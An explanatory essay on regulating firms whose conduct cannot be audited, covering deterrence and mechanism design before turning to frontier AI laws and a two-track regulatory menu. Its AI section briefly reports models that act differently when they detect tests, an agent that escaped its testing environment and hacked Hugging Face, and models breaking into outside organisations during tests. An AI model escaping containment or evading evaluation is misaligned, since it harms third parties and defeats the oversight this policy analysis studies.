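# Self-enforcing regulation of firms when the regulator cannot audit them

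## Regulating a firm whose conduct cannot be checked

Governments regulate firms by writing rules, checking whether firms follow them and penalising those that do not. Checking requires audit capacity, the ability to learn what a firm did through inspection, testing or access to records, and many regulators have little of it. They may lack inspectors, a legal right of entry, staff who understand the technology, or independence from the industry. Some economists study how regulators can still influence firms in these conditions. One approach is a self-enforcing rule, which a firm follows without routine inspection because complying is in its interest.

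Rich countries have the problem too. In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the field, Heyes (2000) points out that official statistics almost always count a plant as compliant until someone shows otherwise. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the audit body of the US Congress, that only 3% of the sources recorded as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An early White House study found that 65% of sources broke the limits, but only 11% of the time. The problem is worse in weak-state settings, meaning countries or sectors where rules exist but inspection, courts or penalties are unreliable. It has also recently arisen with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

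The tools for regulating such a firm come from two literatures, the economics of law enforcement and mechanism design. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the first to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and then, after a long gap, to an article Gary Becker published in 1968. Leonid Hurwicz began mechanism design in 1960. Its practitioners treat a set of rules as a game and ask how to write the rules so that self-interested players with private information still produce the outcome the designer wants.

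### A factory and its filter

Suppose the law requires a factory to run a filter on its chimney day and night. The filter costs $1 million a year to run, and the firm can switch it off from the control room.

The regulator cannot see whether the firm runs the filter at three in the morning, so running it is a hidden action. The firm also knows how dirty the plant's fuel is and how much the filter costs to run there, but the regulator does not. These facts are part of the firm's hidden type. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the standard names for the resulting problems. Adverse selection is the problem of getting people to share private information honestly, and moral hazard is the problem of getting them to act as agreed when nobody can watch.

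With most firms, the regulator can observe neither the underlying cost nor the effort made to reduce it. Laffont (2001), in *Enforcement, Regulation and Development*, models a utility whose cost per unit is β − e, where β is the cost without any effort and e is the reduction from the manager's effort. The regulator can see the cost per unit in the accounts, but not β or e. A high cost may come from an old plant run well or a modern one run carelessly.

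A signal is anything the regulator can observe whose likelihood depends on the firm's type or conduct. Soot on the neighbours' washing, for example, is a signal about the filter. A signal is verifiable if the regulator can also prove it to a court. The regulator learns something if a night watchman mentions in private that the filter was off, but would need evidence such as the log of a sealed meter to prove it. Much of what people would like to require of one another is not verifiable. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of promises "to be creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis", which contracts either omit or leave unenforced except in flagrant cases.

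A scheme is incentive-compatible if telling the truth or complying is each firm's best choice under it. The participation constraint requires that a firm be at least as well off inside the scheme as outside it. A voluntary programme has to meet this constraint, and a compulsory one faces a weaker version because the owner can still close the factory, move it across a border or run it without a licence.

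### What deterrence requires

In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about expected money, this comes down to a short inequality. The firm complies if

p × F ≥ g,

where p is the probability that the regulator detects a violation and collects the fine, F is the fine and g is the gain from violating. Stigler's illustration is a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which deters about as well as a certain loss of $100.

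The factory gains $1 million a year by switching off its filter. If the regulator catches 2% of violators, the fine has to be at least $50 million to offset that gain, because 2% of $50 million is $1 million. The minimum fine would be $10 million if the regulator caught 10% of violators, and $200 million if it caught 0.5%.

Since such a firm responds only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, a government could in principle employ fewer inspectors and punish more harshly. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to push the probability towards zero and raise the punishment to match. He saw a similar approach in the harsh and rarely applied penalties of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and America. If harsher punishment could always replace inspection, weak audit capacity would hardly matter.

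Limits on fines can keep them too low to make up for a low chance of detection. Heyes mentions statutory maximums and a political limit, since severe penalties that fall on very few firms look capricious. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $8 million in assets would gain $1 million from a violation and has a 2% chance of being caught. Even if the fine is $50 million, the firm can lose only $8 million, so its expected loss is $160,000. To deter it, the regulator would have to catch one violator in eight. Large companies can deliberately limit their losses from fines by placing their riskiest operations in a subsidiary with few assets, and Heyes cites evidence that American corporations have done so.

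Stigler adds an objection that would hold even if every firm could pay any fine. Someone who faces the maximum penalty for a small offence has no reason not to commit a larger one. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Likewise, a factory that would be ruined for running an hour without the filter may as well leave it off all year.

The detection rate depends partly on the firm. Heyes describes plants that set up "sanitized areas", clean but useless sections that lower an inspector's chance of finding the dirty outlet. In the United States, where inspectors had to begin work outside the perimeter fence, a firm could make itself harder to inspect by buying more land. In Heyes's model of this behaviour, more frequent inspections push firms towards opaque technology and may leave the air dirtier, while more thorough inspections push them towards transparent technology.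 Firms can also spend on lawyers for the same purpose. Heyes repeats a remark by William Reilly, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose an inspection clears a guilty plant with probability a and condemns an innocent one with probability b, and let p now be the chance that an inspection takes place. A cheating plant expects to pay p(1 − a)F and an honest plant expects to pay pbF. Deterrence depends on the difference, p(1 − a − b)F, so wrongful convictions weaken it just as wrongful acquittals do, as Polinsky and Shavell emphasise. With a at 30% and b at 20%, deterrence falls by half, and the factory's $50 million fine has to rise to $100 million to make up for it. When a and b add up to 100%, no fine deters cheating, however large it is.

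### Why some signal is indispensable

That last case is an instance of a general limit. Let s stand for whatever the regulator observes, whether a meter reading, a complaint or the absence of complaints. Let T(s) be the amount the factory pays when the regulator observes s, with rewards as negative payments. The factory's net gain from cheating is then

g − Σ [P(s | cheat) − P(s | comply)] × T(s),

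where the sum runs over everything the regulator might observe. If each observation is equally likely whether or not the filter runs, every bracket is zero and the net gain is simply g. The payment schedule has dropped out. Ruinous fines, generous subsidies and audits of paperwork that would look the same either way all leave the owner $1 million better off with the filter off.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), reaches the same conclusion about wages. An employer who is content with the easier of two actions by a worker can pay a flat wage. To get the harder action, the employer has to vary pay with the evidence. The best contract varies it according to the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed result is if the worker took the harder action than if the worker took the easier one.

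Even a poor signal can meet this requirement. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that any additional information about the hidden action, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. It only has to bear on the action. In his insurance example, locks affect whether burglars get in but not how much they take. The customer should therefore pay the same fixed sum after any break-in, and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss, however large, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the locks.

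A faint signal needs large stakes. If the gap between the harshest penalty and the best reward is M, and cheating raises the chance of incriminating observations by at most d, no scheme can create an incentive larger than d × M. Becker's inequality is the special case where d is the detection probability and M is the fine. A regulator who can raise neither must find a different observation with a larger d, or put something other than a fine at stake. Some managers will run the filter out of conscience, but this calculation covers only the incentive a regulator can add through money.

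### Where a substitute signal can come from

Every workable scheme for a regulator that cannot inspect firms therefore relies on a substitute for inspection. There are six main substitutes, and each can fail in its own way.

| Source | At the factory | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own choices | The owner picks one of several permits, and the choice gives away the plant's costs | Every kind of plant prefers the same permit |
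| Test results | A laboratory samples the chimney gas before the permit comes up for renewal | The plant runs the filter only for the test |
| Other people's knowledge | A night-shift worker, a neighbour or a private auditor reports what happened | The factory pays or frightens the person who knows |
| A cheap proxy | The regulator reads the filter's electricity meter | The plant uses the electricity without cleaning the gas |
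| Realised harm | Crops die downwind | The damage comes late, or nobody can trace it to one chimney |
| Future dealings | The owner wants next year's permit | The owner plans to sell up |

Future dealings fit this list imperfectly because they supply only the stake, and the regulator still needs one of the other sources to know when to withhold the permit. The sources also differ in how much the firm controls them. An auditor whom the factory hires and pays has an obvious reason to report that the chimney is clean. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat was designed to measure this problem.

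Which source suits a case depends on who already has the information. Polinsky and Shavell use this to explain why accident law relies mostly on private lawsuits. The victim usually knows who caused the injury, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to sue. Victims of pollution often do not know who caused it, so the state has to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell also compare penalties for a dangerous act with penalties for the harm itself. Suppose a substandard chemical tank has a one-in-twenty chance of leaking, and a leak does $20 million of damage. A $1 million fine for each bad tank then deters as well as a $20 million fine for each leak, and far more owners can pay it. But someone has to inspect the tanks to find the bad ones, whereas a leak may be noticed without an inspection.

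### Asking the firm: the revelation principle

The easiest way to learn a firm's hidden type is to ask, but the firm may choose its answer to get the outcome it wants. Holmström saw this before he became an economist, when he collected data from the factories of Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, for a model to help headquarters allocate investment. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers to supply so that their own plans would be funded.

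A theorem called the revelation principle shows how much a regulator can achieve without being able to check a firm's conduct. If a scheme produces some result when every participant acts in their own interest, another scheme can produce the same result by asking participants for the truth and ensuring that they lose nothing by telling it.

Suppose the regulator exempts any plant that files a form claiming high filter costs, and low-cost plants file the form too. An equivalent scheme would ask each plant for its true cost and exempt both kinds. A low-cost plant would then have no reason to lie, because it would be exempt if it told the truth. The proof in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) uses the same reasoning. In the original scheme, a firm of type t sends some message m(t). The new scheme asks each firm for its type and gives a firm that reports t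 the outcome it would have received by sending m(t). A firm that could now gain by reporting a false type t′ could have gained before by sending m(t′), and it chose not to. Myerson extends the argument to hidden actions by adding a mediator who recommends to each participant the action they would have chosen anyway.

Keeping reports honest requires some sacrifice, as the exempted low-cost plant shows. Myerson calculates the sacrifice in an example about trade. An object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, each with equal probability, and a mediator proposes to split the difference between the values they report. A seller who values the object at nothing expects $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming the higher value, so the plan fails to keep the seller honest. Among the plans that treat both sides alike, the best one that keeps both honest deliberately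 blocks a mutually beneficial sale in one negotiation in twelve.

The principle matters most for negative results, because showing that no honest scheme can reach a goal is enough to show that no scheme can. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) applies this reasoning to the sale of a piano from one person to another. When participation is voluntary, no honest scheme secures every worthwhile sale, so no scheme does. Similarly, if a regulator can show that no honest scheme meets its goal, it can stop looking for a better questionnaire.

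The principle has two limits in practice. Myerson assumes a trustworthy mediator, which a regulator may not be. A plant that admits to low costs this year has to believe that the regulator will not use the admission to tighten its limit next year. The Academy adds that a scheme may have several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Firms may settle on a worse one than the designer intended.

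### Not seeing, seldom seeing and not punishing

Regulators have different weaknesses, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. Some cannot observe what firms do at all. Laffont notes that a regulator can tie a utility's prices to its costs only if it can observe those costs, and that many poor countries still could not run an income tax. A regulator in this position first needs another indicator of what firms do.

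Other regulators can verify compliance, but only through isolated, costly visits. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study this case in *Relational Enforcement*. An inspector who trusts the firm to comply has no reason to pay for a visit, but the firm has no reason to comply unless it expects visits. The paper opens with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. To save money, the US aviation regulator had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work.

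In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, repeated dealings can sustain such an arrangement. If the inspector misses a visit that is due, the firm concludes that the inspector is no longer vigilant and stops making an effort, so the inspector keeps coming to prevent this. The visits can be predictable because the model assumes that non-compliance lasts, which is not true of the factory. A corroded filter will still be corroded on the day of the visit, but an owner who knows the date can flip a switch that morning. Inspections therefore have to be a surprise when a firm can reverse its conduct at will.

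Some regulators can observe violations but cannot punish them. Laffont gives examples from African telecommunications. The operator in Côte d'Ivoire repeatedly missed the quality and expansion targets in its contract, and the regulator never imposed the penalties the contract provided for. Ghana's fixed-line monopoly entered the mobile business although its terms forbade this. In Tanzania the regulator tried to stop the dominant mobile company from operating outside its licensed region, but after a crisis that drew in the courts and the President, all mobile licences became national. These violations were public, so detection in Becker's inequality was close to certain, but the fine was close to zero. A better signal of the firms' conduct would therefore not have changed the outcome.

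Laffont also works out what a regulator can do without any power to enforce a contract. The contract must then enforce itself, so it has to leave the firm at least as well off as if it walked away, whatever the firm's costs turn out to be. Because a low-cost firm can pass for a high-cost one, the regulator must leave it a profit to keep it from doing so. To limit that profit, the regulator demands less effort from high-cost firms than it otherwise would.

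## What governments can and cannot check at frontier AI companies

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier AI developers. The EU can demand access to the models, while the state laws mostly require developers to describe their own precautions and report serious incidents. The EU gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

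### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request information, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

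The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output) and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can request every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot follow their work. But they normally have to start with documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation of compliance only if the information already gathered is insufficient, although the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks.

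The state laws rely mainly on documents that developers write. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California have identical requirements for these frameworks and for reports on new models. Illinois borrowed much from both states and added a yearly audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

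| Law | Start | Main duties of large developers | What officials can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Document models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Documents on request, and if necessary the model, its code and its servers |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 15 days | Published documents and incident reports |
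| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register, publish a framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Published documents, incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | File a disclosure statement, publish a framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours, hire an independent auditor | Published documents, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and a redacted audit report |

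New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a large developer as one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois can fine developers for breaking the frameworks they write, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. The state also defines reportable incidents narrowly, as death, bodily injury, catastrophic damage, and models deceiving their developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers would not have to report a theft of model weights that hurt no one.

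The fines are small for companies of this size. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has the same limits. By Becker's inequality, a $1 million fine deters a first violation only if the company would gain less than $1 million from it, even when detection is certain. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million, enough to offset a gain of €60 million if the chance of detection is one in ten.

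The United States has no federal statute of this kind. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators before release. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the framework for being voluntary but warned that it could still become a gatekeeping regime (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also depend on developers' consent.

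Within weeks, the federal government went beyond consent and ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch, citing national security. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. The government had not given outsiders a way to verify whatever evidence it had. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) observed that nobody had a neutral way to settle the dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become licensing in practice, also citing limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

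*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would increase audit capacity the most because it would put government evaluators inside the companies. None had become law by early December 2026.

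### Who would do the checking

The EU's AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned numbers inadequate. It recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

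The office also lacked equipment when its powers began. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself. Until these are ready, evaluators will have to rely more on the developer's own systems or on outside experts.

New York started later, and its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, announced its first full-time hire in September 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that existing staff at the regulator were already working on the law and that more hires would follow. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, but does not give the office's final size. A new centre at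 Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. The state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November.

The emergency management agencies of California and Illinois receive incident reports. Illinois also charges large developers the cost of administering its law, so the agency's budget can grow with the work. But more money alone would not let its officials see what happens inside the companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text before signature, gives the private auditor unredacted documents and all other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The state receives the auditor's report only after the developer has redacted it.

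### What outsiders can observe

Anyone can use a released model, read the documents its developer publishes and see that a large data centre exists. These observations leave out much of what a safety regulator would want to know. Many training methods could have produced the same visible behaviour. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. It may also run twenty tests and publish only the fifteen that went well, without readers learning about the other five.

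A company's effort is especially hard to judge because a good safety result, like the costs of Laffont's utility, can have several explanations. The company may have worked hard on its safeguards, had a model that was easy to make safe, or chosen an easy test.

Testing a model directly gives weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests, because a model may behave differently when it detects one. Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so evaluators have less to read.

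In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic models broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked leading developers basic questions, such as whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a second set of requests, to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office could see for itself that those summaries were missing, but it had to ask developers how well they contained their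 models.

The law may not cover a model during testing, when outsiders know least about it. Lawyers told reporters that the EU's AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed, but said that the rules do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, officials could not use their right to examine weights and servers until then. Laws in New York and Illinois cover internal use before release, but officials there see only summaries written by the developer.

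### Is verification the binding constraint?

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, thinks that verification limits what any regulation of AI development can achieve. His *Regulating AI Development* (2026) begins with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants, reactors and special materials, which satellites, seismic sensors and air samples can help detect and international inspectors can examine. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences.

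Koonin thinks AI development leaves no distinctive trace. A data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one used for weather forecasting. The finished model is a file that someone can copy in seconds, and the methods for building it are public. He also doubts that governments can supervise AI companies the way they supervise banks. Banks depend on the government for charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model.

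This is a stronger argument against a worldwide limit on AI than against regulation of known companies. Koonin's example of a hidden project is a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) trained on rented computers. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. With 15 trillion tokens, the total comes to

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

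or about one-sixteenth of the threshold in New York and Illinois. Such a project could be dangerous and hard to find, but it is not the kind of developer these laws cover. Large frontier developers have high revenues and well-known names, so finding them is easy.

Moving abroad would not necessarily free AI companies from supervision. New York's RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). The EU also regulates models offered on its market. A developer that wants customers in these places has market access to lose, much as a bank has a charter to lose. Its threat to leave is more credible if it can do without those customers.

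Koonin accepts that domestic transparency is workable. He would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to give a government body access to them. He objects to presenting this as control over AI development worldwide. A regulator dealing with a known company would still have difficulty finding out whether the records are complete and the safeguards work.

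Better access and more technical staff could close much of that gap. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. If the 160 supervisors in Pour Demain's proposal covered ten developers, each developer would have sixteen. A team of that size with the same access as employees could repeat published tests, run new ones and check whether a safeguard was switched on. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues for consistent checks of this kind against public safety benchmarks.

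The Commission would still face several obstacles with a much larger staff. It has to specify in each access decision which components it wants to access and by what technical means, so it needs to know a good deal about a company's systems before it sees them. Evaluators also cannot tell from a finished model which warnings the company ignored while building it. They need internal records for that, and the company decides what to write down. Employees who are willing to come forward can fill some of the gaps.

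Regulators also have to be willing to act on what they find. Soares reports that when the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". More engineers would help the AI Office detect violations, but would do little to protect it from such pressure.

Hiring and access therefore look most useful for checking claims about a particular model at a particular time. Koonin's doubts apply more strongly to what a company did before the evaluators arrived, and to developers that no government knows about. He supports public funding for interpretability research, which studies a network's internal structure to try to work out what it has learned, because progress would make verification easier.

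### How a developer differs from a polluting factory

An environmental agency may have thousands of chimneys to watch, but there are so few leading AI developers that a regulator could assign a permanent team to each. The regulator would also have fewer companies to compare, however. An inspector who visits a hundred similar plants learns how much soot a well-run one produces. With only a handful of developers, each using different methods, it is harder to tell whether an unusual result comes from carelessness or a different design.

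A sealed meter can record when a factory's filter runs, but AI regulators have no comparable instrument for measuring how much care a company takes over safety. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is based on how much computation went into training a model. It helps identify the models that need attention, but two developers can use the same amount of computing power and take very different precautions.

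Filters usually wear out slowly, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days, and an evaluation of the old version may then be a poor guide to the new one. The state laws therefore require a new report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Regulators must keep up with these changes while following procedures designed to be fair. The Commission, for example, must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before fining it.

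The hardest difference to overcome is that the worst AI harms may be very rare. A factory's smoke damages crops every year, so evidence about the factory accumulates. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing such an incident each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The chance of going ten years without an incident is about 90% for the careful developer (0.99¹⁰) and 82% for the careless one (0.98¹⁰). A clean ten-year record is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely for the careful developer as for the careless one.

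## Offering firms a choice of rules

Outsiders learn little about a developer's risks from a clean record, but the developer may know much more from its own testing. A regulator can try to learn what the developer knows by offering several sets of rules and letting each firm pick one, which economists call screening. This works if risky firms would prefer a different set of rules from the one that suits safe firms, because each firm's choice then reveals whether it is safe or risky.

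According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1986 that an authority can make up for not knowing a monopoly's costs by letting the monopoly choose from a menu of contracts. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, later brought such menus to the United Kingdom. It applied them first to companies' investment and then to all their spending, as the consultancy Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) describes. The water regulator, Ofwat, used a menu for total spending in its 2014 price review.

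The timing of the choice matters. Ofwat let water companies make their final choice after they had seen its assessment of their costs. Anglian Water (2015), one of the companies, argued that the menu could therefore no longer make companies tell the truth. Anglian had an interest in the menu's design, but its argument had some merit, because the choices came too late to inform the assessments.

### A utility with private costs

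Suppose Laffont's utility supplies 10 million units a year at a cost of β − e dollars each. The cost before any effort, β, is $30 if the network is modern and $34 if it is old. Managers can cut the cost by e dollars a unit, at a burden to themselves worth e²/2 million dollars. The regulator sees the final cost, reimburses it and pays a fee on top.

The best effort level is 10 whether the firm's network is modern or old, because at that level cutting the unit cost by another dollar would save about $10 million and add about $10 million to the managers' burden. A modern network should therefore supply a unit for $20 and an old one for $24. The regulator offers a contract for each of these cost targets, but it cannot tell which network the firm has.

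The fees are the difficult part. To reach $24, a firm with an old network needs an effort of 10, which is a burden of $50 million. A firm with a modern network needs an effort of only 6, a burden of $18 million. If the fee for reaching $24 is $50 million, the modern firm can take that contract and keep $32 million. To prevent this, the fees must satisfy the incentive constraint

U(modern) ≥ U(old) + Φ,

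where U is what each type gains from its own contract and Φ is the $32 million of effort that the modern firm saves by posing as an old one. A similar constraint keeps the old firm away from the $20 target.

In Laffont's model, the firm signs before it learns its type. The participation constraint therefore concerns only its average payoff:

ν × U(modern) + (1 − ν) × U(old) ≥ 0,

where ν is the chance that the network is modern. Let ν be three in four. The regulator can then pay $58 million for reaching $20 and $26 million for reaching $24. The modern firm gains $8 million from either contract, so it has no reason to avoid the harder target. The old firm loses $24 million, but would lose $40 million if it tried to reach $20. The average payoff is zero, so the firm is willing to sign. Both types make the best effort, and the public pays no excess profit on average. The regulator does as well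 as if it could see everything.

### When the regulator cannot impose a loss

This result requires a court or regulator that can hold the old firm to a contract on which it loses $24 million. Without one, the firm will walk away or demand new terms once it discovers its costs, and the regulator must instead use Laffont's self-enforcing contract, under which no type of firm loses money.

The price of such a contract is a profit, or rent, for the modern firm and weaker effort from the old one. With the targets unchanged, the fee for the old firm's target would have to cover its whole $50 million burden, and the rent would be $32 million. An easier target for the old firm reduces the rent. Laffont's formula for the old firm's effort is

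ψ′(e) = q − [λ / (1 + λ)] × [ν / (1 − ν)] × Φ′(e),

where ψ′ is the burden of a little more effort, q is output, λ is the loss to society from raising a dollar in taxes, and Φ′ is how fast the rent grows with the old firm's effort. If λ is one-third, the old firm's effort falls from 10 to 7.

| | Strong enforcement | Self-enforcing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Modern network's cost per unit | $20 | $20 |
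| Modern network's payoff | $8 million | $20 million |
| Old network's cost per unit | $24 | $27 |
| Old network's payoff | −$24 million | $0 |

With output held fixed, weak enforcement costs society $6.5 million a year on average. Of this, $5 million comes from raising taxes to pay the rent and $1.5 million from the old firm's weaker effort.

Strong courts don't help the regulator if the firm already knows its type when it signs, because the firm will refuse a contract on which it expects to lose money. The regulator then faces the same constraints as one with weak courts. A rule for AI companies that already sell a model is closer to this case than to Laffont's best case.

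The African telephone companies that broke their terms without penalty also resisted smaller obligations that were costly. In Côte d'Ivoire, the national operator charged a rival payphone company 65 CFA francs per unit of calling time and its own payphone customers 73, a difference too small for the rival to compete. In August 1998 the regulator ordered the operator to charge at least 85 francs at its own phones. The operator refused for a long time, then gave in but began to delay connecting its rivals' phones. In Ghana, disputes over interconnection kept a second fixed-line company out of the market for years. Helping a competitor was against each incumbent's interest, and neither regulator could force it to do so.

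Governments break their promises too. The first two mobile operators in Tanzania complained that the government had promised to allow only two or three companies and then ignored the limit. A firm that expects broken promises will place little value on favourable terms in a menu. Laffont notes that governments and firms in Latin America renegotiated infrastructure concessions after only 2.1 years on average.

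Laffont also considers regulators between these extremes, who can enforce a loss-making contract with some probability and can raise that probability by spending more. This spending is worth less where renegotiation is quick and cheap, and less still where officials are corrupt. A low-cost firm will pay an official to hide proof of its low costs, so the government has to reward officials for honesty, and reward them more when the rent at stake is larger. In the model, a government in a more corrupt country does best by setting high-cost firms easier targets and spending less on enforcement. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries*, argue that infrastructure reforms often disappointed because policymakers relied on theory that did not suit countries with weak institutions.

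Simple menus can work well if firms do not differ too much. William Rogerson compared the best menu with a choice between just two contracts, a fixed price and full reimbursement of costs. When every cost level was equally likely, the simple choice achieved at least three-quarters of the gain that the best menu offered over reimbursing everyone. Chu and Sappington found in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* that this share could fall below 20% when costs varied widely and high costs were much more common. Replacing the fixed price with a contract that shared costs raised the share above 80%. A regulator that offers two contracts to very different firms may therefore lose much of the benefit of screening.

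### Two tracks for AI developers

In March 2026 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer applied this reasoning to AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI*. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that selected on merit better than people did, because the legal risk was too great.

According to a summary of the article, Fryer proposes letting developers choose between two tracks. A developer can open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or it can disclose nothing and accept strict liability, which means it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A safe developer should have little to lose from openness, while a risky one should prefer liability to the danger of being exposed by an audit.

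Whether they do depends on the numbers. Suppose a safe developer causes expected harm of $1 million a year and a risky one $20 million. The open track, A, costs $2 million, plus a $60 million fine if the auditor discovers that the developer is risky, which happens with probability q. The liability track, B, costs a $5 million fee plus the actual harm.

| Expected cost, $ million | Track A | Track B |
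|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Risky developer | 2 + 60q | 5 + 20 = 25 |

The safe developer chooses A. The risky one chooses B only if 2 + 60q is at least 25, so q must be at least 23/60, or about 38%. The fee keeps safe developers out of B. Without it, they would pay $1 million under B and $2 million under A, so they would choose B along with any risky developers that feared the audit.

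The menu reduces the need for audits because the regulator only has to audit developers on track A. If an audit exposes a risky developer 80% of the time, the regulator must audit about 48% of the developers on that track. If an audit exposes one only 30% of the time, even auditing all of them is not enough unless the fine rises to about $77 million.

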